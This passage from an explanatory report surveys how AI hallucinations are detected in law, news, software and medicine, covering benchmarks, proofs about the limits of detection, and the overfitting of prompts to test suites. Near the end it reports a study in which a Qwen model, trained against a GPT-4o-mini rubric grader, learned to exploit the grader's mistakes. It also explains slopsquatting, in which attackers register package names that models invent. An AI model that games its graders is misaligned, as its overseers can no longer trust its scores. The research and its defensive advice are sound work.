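The researchers then tested automated checkers on 1,300 excerpts, many with planted errors. The best checker, an agent that used GPT-5 and legal search tools, caught 84.4% of the errors and had an F1 of 55.0%. Its precision was therefore about 41%, so roughly three in five of its flags counted as false alarms. Some of those flags may have caught real errors in the original briefs, since the agent also found mistakes in other briefs written before language models were in use.

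The agent caught 83.2% of the misstated rulings but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. It sometimes failed because it could not get the page numbers or opinions it needed without a subscription. People who represent themselves in court often have the same problem.

Checking a citation can be difficult even when the model has the cited text. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models the text of the cited page or case and asked whether it supported the lawyer's point. Verma altered real citations by replacing the case with an unrelated one, replacing it with another case from the same document, or changing only the page number. The table shows results for four of the 14 model configurations on court opinions.

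| Model | Unrelated case: recall | Case from the same document: recall | Wrong page: recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

The models tended to miss a wrong page citation if the page discussed the same topic. Telling them to check the specific page cited raised recall for these errors by 10 to 28 percentage points but also caused more false alarms. A few of the planted errors may not be errors, because another page of the same ruling can support the same point. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs.

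The planted errors may also differ from those in AI-written briefs. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) presents a test set based on the explanations that lawyers put in parentheses after a citation. The researchers took these explanations from briefs submitted to New York's highest court and altered them so that the cited source no longer supported them. These errors are closer to those a model makes when it cites the right ruling but misdescribes it.

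A law firm can automate the lookup and block any citation that fails until someone finds the case. But a lawyer still has to read the cited page, because even the best models in Verma's test missed around 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions.

### News and public information: answers that change from day to day

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff graded the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They compared the chatbots' answers with benchmark answers they had written and graded factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility (which includes balance on political questions).

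Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims about the sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes gave different answers to the same question on different days. They also presented outdated information as current. Several described rules that apply in only one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A check for contradictions would miss this last error if the chatbot made it every day.

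A single test can easily miss an error that comes and goes. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly on one day in seven, at random, a test on one day has an 86% chance of missing the error. Ten daily tests have a $1-(6/7)^{10}$, or 79%, chance of catching it at least once. An operator whose assistant answers questions about public services should therefore spread its tests over several days.

A separate analysis by Full Fact (2026) looked at fake images and false claims circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact had published articles about it. An automated check might have had no reliable article to compare the answers with before publication, but afterwards it could have used Full Fact's article.

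People also graded the answers in one of the largest news studies, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 media organisations in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found that the assistants routinely misrepresented the news in every language and country they tested.

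Questions about government services are easier to check because there is an official source. The Open Data Institute's CitizenQuery-UK benchmark compares models' answers with the government website gov.uk. Every model's answers varied widely in quality. When the prompt included example answers, the models wrote shorter, less accurate answers with more material that gov.uk did not support. An operator who adds examples to a prompt to improve the style of the answers should therefore rerun the factual tests.

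For international news, the choice of source can cause errors. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports an audit that tested six chatbots on news from six regional BBC services, five of which publish in languages other than English. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia ranked first. These sites may give different figures from the local report. A checker that searches the same English sites may approve a figure that conflicts with the article the user asked about.

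### Software: package names that don't exist

Programmers often install packages of ready-made code from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model may tell a programmer to install a package that doesn't exist. This error is easy to check for because the registry lists every package it offers.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming prompts each. A program extracted the package names from the answers and looked them up in the live registries. It counted a name as invented only if two lookup methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, or if someone registered it after the model answered. No person had to grade the answers. The last column of the table excludes refusals, which here include answers without usable code.

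| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of prompts refused | Share of all answers with an invented name | Share after excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 1.27% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 18.77% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 8.11% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 1.97% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 31.51% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

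GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per package mention but the lowest rate per answer. Its rate per answer is low mainly because it refused nearly a third of the prompts, and a refusal contains no package names. Excluding refusals, its rate per answer is the third highest. Churilov ran it with minimal reasoning to save money, so the refusal rate may not apply to other settings.

Every model invented a larger share of Python names (4.4% to 6.0%) than JavaScript names (1.7% to 2.9%). Rates were also higher for prompts written by a language model than for real questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, so a company that tests only with generated prompts may overestimate how often its programmers will see invented names.

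Even this test had a faulty oracle at first. The study's three earlier versions, the first from May 2026, used old lists of package names and reported hallucination rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. Some packages the models named were released after those lists were made. Others have one name in the registry and another in a program. For example, a programmer installs PyYAML but writes `import yaml` to use it, so a check that looks for "yaml" in the list of packages may wrongly count it as invented. After Churilov corrected these and other mistakes in November, the rates fell by about a fifth. The correction covers only common packages, so some correct names probably still count as hallucinations.

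### Why a registered name can still be dangerous

PyPI and npm let anyone with an email address upload a package, and neither reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask models for code, collect the package names they invent and register malicious packages under those names. This is called slopsquatting. Once the attacker registers a name, a check that only looks up whether the package exists will pass it.

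All five models invented the same 104 package names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Of the 2,282 invented names in the study, 25 (1.1%) were registered as packages within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, although researchers or people protecting the names may have registered others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had been used for malware before the registries removed it.

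A lookup also doesn't show whether a real, harmless package does what the programmer needs. A model might recommend a package for reading spreadsheets when the task is to read PDF files, and Churilov's test would count the name as correct. Running the finished program on a few examples can catch many such mistakes, but this should happen in an isolated environment because just installing a malicious package can cause harm.

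A company can reduce the risk by allowing automatic installation only of packages its staff have approved. For other names, a program can check whether the package is in a database of known malware and when it was first uploaded. A package that appeared last week deserves a closer look, especially if the model's training data ended months earlier.

### How complete and current are the references?

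| Field | Reference | What may be missing | How it can be out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Live package registry | Whether the package is safe and suitable | A saved copy misses new packages |
| Law | Databases of court rulings | Some rulings and page numbers, without a subscription | A later ruling may overturn an earlier one |
| Medicine | The patient's record | Bedside conversations and records from other hospitals | Old mistakes can persist in later notes |
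| News and public information | Official pages and published reports | Reliable reports on very recent claims | Facts and rules can change within a day |

How complete a source is determines what an operator can conclude when a check finds no match in it. If a package name is missing from PyPI, no one can install the package from there, so a program can safely reject an instruction to do so. If a case is missing from a free legal database, it may still be in a subscription one, so someone should look there before calling the case invented. A symptom missing from a patient's record may be real, and the doctor who saw the patient is the best person to ask. A report missing from this morning's news may be false or may have come out since, so the assistant should say that it could not confirm the report and give the time of its latest source.

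## Which errors stay out of reach of automated checks?

Better judges and labels would let the existing checks catch more errors. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved that, even with unlimited computing power and flawless training data, a perfect detector is often impossible if it learns only from true statements. Under the same conditions, a perfect detector is possible if it also receives false statements labelled as false.

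### Learning from true statements alone

In their model, a possible world is the set of statements that are true in it. The detector has a list of possible worlds, $L_1, L_2, \ldots$, and can look up whether a given statement is true in a given world. One of these worlds, $K$, is the real one, but the detector doesn't know which. An adversary shows it statements from $K$ one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, and must eventually show them all.

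The set $G$ consists of all statements that the language model under test can produce, and the detector can look up whether a statement is in $G$. After each example, the detector guesses whether $G\subseteq K$, that is, whether the model produces only true statements. It succeeds if, for every $K$ and $G$, its guesses are all correct from some point on.

Suppose the worlds differ only in the longest trip a travel policy covers. The limit is one day in the first world, two days in the second, and so on, and one more world has no limit. The assistant answers that the policy covers trips of every length. The detector receives only true statements, such as "the policy covers a trip of 12 days".

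The adversary starts by repeating that the policy covers a one-day trip. If it never adds another statement, the limit is one day, so the detector must at some point report a hallucination. The adversary then adds two-day trips and repeats both statements until the detector reports a hallucination again, then adds three-day trips, and so on. If the detector stops reporting hallucinations at some stage, it is wrong in the world where the limit is the longest trip listed so far. If it reports one at every stage, the adversary ends up listing trips of every length, so the policy has no limit and the assistant was right, but the detector has reported a hallucination infinitely often. So no detector can succeed in all of these worlds.

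The paper's illustration doesn't work. Its worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and Karbasi and colleagues state that no detector exists for them. But the adversary must eventually show the smallest number in the true world, which is 2 if that world is the even numbers, so a detector that always guesses the multiples of the smallest number shown so far will settle on the right world. The mistake does not affect the proof of the theorem.

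The theorem is that detection is possible for exactly those collections of worlds in which a learner could eventually identify the real world from true statements. E. Mark Gold studied this learning problem for languages in 1967. His learner hears only correct sentences and must work out which language they belong to. If a learner exists for a collection of worlds, detection is easy. Once the learner has settled on a world, a program searches all statements for one that the model produces and that is false in that world.

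The proof in the other direction uses a detector to build a learner. The learner discards any world that lacks a statement seen so far. This eventually removes every world that lacks a true statement, but not those that contain all the true statements and some false ones as well. The learner therefore gives each remaining world to the detector as if it were a model's output, and the detector eventually flags those with false statements. From some point on, the first world on the list to pass both tests is the real one.

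Dana Angluin proved in 1980 when such learning is possible. Each world $L_i$ needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements $T_i$ such that no world $L_j$ satisfies

$$T_i\subseteq L_j\subsetneq L_i.$$

No smaller world inside $L_i$ may contain the whole tell-tale. The travel policy without a limit has no tell-tale, because any finite set of covered trips has a longest one, say 90 days, and the world with a 90-day limit contains every trip in the set. Many other simple collections fail in the same way.

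### Why labelled errors change the answer

In the second version of the problem, the adversary must eventually show every possible statement, labelled true or false. The detector reports a hallucination if the model produces any statement labelled false, and otherwise reports none. This method works for every collection because any false statement the model can produce will eventually appear with its label. In the travel example, the label "false" on "the policy covers a trip of 31 days" is enough to show that the assistant is wrong.

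This supports training detectors on labelled errors, but the proof guarantees little about a real detector. The method in the proof only looks up labelled statements. It never predicts whether an unlabelled statement is false, and it reports no hallucination until someone has labelled one of the model's false statements. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

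Even one mistake can matter in the related problem of learning from true statements. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of worlds that each have exactly one false statement. A learner can identify the world from a correct list, because the false statement is the only one that never appears. But if the list may contain one mistake, an adversary can include every statement, and the list then fits every world equally well.

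### A perfect detector and a useful one

The theorem is about whether a model hallucinates at all, and a model counts as hallucinating even if only one of its billion possible statements is false. An insurer already knows that its assistant makes some mistakes and wants to know which answers are wrong, or how often they are wrong.

The range of questions is also limited in practice. If the insurer only covers trips of up to a year, staff can write down the right answer for each of the 365 possible lengths. The theorem is no obstacle when there are finitely many statements, because each world can be its own tell-tale.

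Experts can estimate a model's error rate by checking a random sample of its answers, without knowing every fact about the world. Suppose they check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no errors. If 1% of the model's answers were wrong, the chance of this result would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably below 1%. This estimate applies only to questions like those in the sample.

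Karbasi and colleagues argue that real detection is even harder than in their model, which leaves out noisy data and limits on computation. This is true of perfect detection, but a useful error rate may still be achievable. They suggest studying detectors that only have to tell whether hallucinations exceed some threshold. A result on a related problem, producing new correct statements after seeing examples, gives some reason for optimism. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that for some collections, no program can eventually stop making errors, but a program can make the share of errors fall to zero.

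### Arguments from computability

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) argues that every language model must give some wrong answers because it is a computer program. Its proof lists all possible models and all possible questions. It defines the correct answer to the first question as one that the first model doesn't give, the correct answer to the second as one that neither of the first two models gives, and so on. Each model is therefore wrong on every question from its own place in the list onwards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that a second model used as a checker is also on the list, so the same argument applies to it.

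*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) uses a more natural question, whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. But a model can avoid making a false statement by abstaining.

The first argument assumes that the correct answers are chosen to make the models wrong, and nothing suggests that facts about insurance or medicine are like that. *Hallucination is Inevitable* itself proves that a model can be free of hallucinations if the truth belongs to certain restricted sets of functions. Both arguments also ignore how often each question is asked. Suppose users ask the first question on the list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth has infinitely many errors, but it gives a wrong answer only about one time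 in a million ($1/2^{20}$).

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough good training data and a suitable training method can bring the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. The proof assumes nothing about how facts relate to one another, so the amount of data it requires may be impractical. Still, the result means that limits on computability do not explain the error rates of current models.

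### Gaps in practical checks

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, describes a limit that operators meet in practice. In the worst case, no signal inside a model can certify that a statement is true. A program can certify only that outside evidence supports the statement, and the verdict can change with the evidence. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* checked the same biographies against two sources, and the share of supported claims was about 20 percentage points lower with the person's Wikipedia article than with web search results.

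The reference itself may contain errors. Fox and colleagues found discrepancies in every clinical note they audited, with an average of about 11 material ones per note in one collection and 7 in the other. In one note, a doctor's remark to a patient, "i think you've got a little contusion", was recorded as a definite diagnosis. A test that used this note as its reference would pass an AI-written note with the same unjustified certainty and might fail one that kept the doctor's uncertainty.

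A fact can also change before anyone updates the reference. If a hospital in Spain stops accepting direct payment from the insurer on Monday, and an assistant still recommends it on Tuesday, checking the recommendation against the insurer's outdated documents or the stored answer won't reveal the error.

Listing the necessary facts first helps a judge find omissions, but even this method failed when Fox and colleagues removed a finding from the examination section of a note and left the reference to it in the doctor's conclusion. No automated check in the study flagged the note. Doctors may do better, since an earlier study cited in the paper found that they caught omissions about as often as other errors.

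An answer can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a customer asks whether the policy covers skiing, and the assistant replies, "Many of our customers claim for skiing injuries every winter." The customer concludes that the policy covers skiing, but those customers had bought an add-on. A claim-by-claim check passes the answer. Developers could ask a judge model to write down what the customer is likely to conclude and compare that with the policy, but its output may not include the conclusion the customer actually draws.

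Some questions have no settled answer. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of the continuum hypothesis, which concerns whether any infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. It can't be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, so a test with "yes" or "no" as its stored answer would reject the best response, which is to explain that the question can't be settled from those axioms. An insurer has the same problem if no court has decided whether an electric scooter is a "motor vehicle" under its policy. The stored answer should be that the matter is open, and someone has to update it when a court rules.

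A model and its judge can both have learned the same falsehood, such as the myth that people must wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing. The model then repeats it in every sample, as with other self-consistent errors, and the judge marks it correct. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, so a probe can fail to distinguish a learned falsehood from a fact. Token probabilities can fail for the same reason. In *PARALLAX* (2026), a comparison of hallucination detectors, they had an AUROC of only 0.54 on TruthfulQA, which is designed around common misconceptions.

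Giving the same judge different instructions may not help either. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tested a model that judged whether evidence supported a claim. The model was wrong on 49 of 120 test items with its original prompt and with all seven alternatives. With the best alternative, it was right on every item it got right with any of the others, so no vote among the alternatives could have improved on that result.

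Finally, customers may ask questions unlike any in the suite. If a volcanic eruption closes the airspace over Europe, thousands of customers may ask about cancelled flights in one day, and the suite may have no question about volcanoes. Arbuzov and colleagues warn that new documents, users or rules can cause kinds of failure that are not on an operator's existing list.

| Kind of error | Checks that can catch it | Checks that catch it in part | Checks that miss it |
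|---|---|---|---|
| False detail that varies between samples | Stored answer, outside source, resampling | Probe, judge without a source | Search for contradictions within one answer |
| False answer that the model repeats | Stored answer, outside source | Rewording, probe, second model | Resampling |
| Addition that the documents do not support | Claim-by-claim check that requires support | Resampling | Check that flags only contradictions |
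| Real source that does not support the claim | Check that reads the cited passage | Check that reads only a summary of the source | Lookup of whether the source exists |
| Error in the reference | Independent source that is correct | Judge that happens to know the fact | Any comparison with the faulty reference |
| Fact that has changed | Source updated since the change | Resampling, if the model learned both versions | Stored answers and documents from before the change |
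| Omission | Staff-written list of facts the answer must include | List of facts extracted by a model | Check of the claims in the answer |
| True statement that misleads | None reliably | Judge asked what the reader would conclude | Check of whether each claim is true |
| Question with no settled answer | Stored answer that explains the disagreement | Resampling, if the model takes different sides | Stored "yes" or "no" |
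| False belief shared by model and judge | Stored answer, authoritative source | Probe, judge from another developer | Resampling, judge without a source |
| Error on a question unlike any in the suite | Live check against a source that covers the subject | Live resampling, probe trained on other subjects | Release test |

### Tuning until the suite passes

If the insurer changes its prompt after each failed test until the suite passes, some changes will make the assistant better in general, but others will help only with those questions. Some prompts will also score well by luck. If the insurer tries 100 prompts that each have an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, and their scores vary independently, the best one will score about 87% on a suite of 200 questions. It will still answer only about 80% of new questions correctly.

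Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured this effect by having GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models. In the 17 runs that produced a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the questions used to choose that prompt, but by only 5.2 points on unseen questions. In a separate experiment, accuracy on the test questions was 95.3% when GPT-5 received them as feedback and 73.4% when it did not.

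On a legal task, GPT-4o-mini gained 12 points on the 25 questions used to choose the prompt and lost 2 points on 49 unseen ones. The loss amounted to only one question because 8 wrong answers became right and 9 right answers became wrong. An operator who compares only the total scores would miss these changes, some of which may be random variation between runs.

Small test suites make the problem worse. In *BayesPO* (2026), a prompt tuned on six examples included a length rule that probably suited those examples, and accuracy on the full test fell from 81% to 49%. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, two prompts tied on 24 development questions but differed by 8 points on 120 new ones. Tuning can still improve results on new topics. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports that a tuned prompt raised the score from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about topics not used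 in tuning, a smaller gain than on the tuning questions.

Training a model against an automated checker can have a stronger effect, because the model can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini rewarded each answer for meeting a list of criteria, and a panel of three stronger models judged the same answers without affecting the training. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly counted as met, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Often the answer met only one part of a two-part criterion, for example by giving a drug's dose but not the required warning.

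The HealthBench score, which was not used in training, peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger checker, the share of wrongly credited criteria stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end. But when judges compared whole answers without the list of criteria, they preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct. The list rewarded the model for including information and did too little to penalise false statements.
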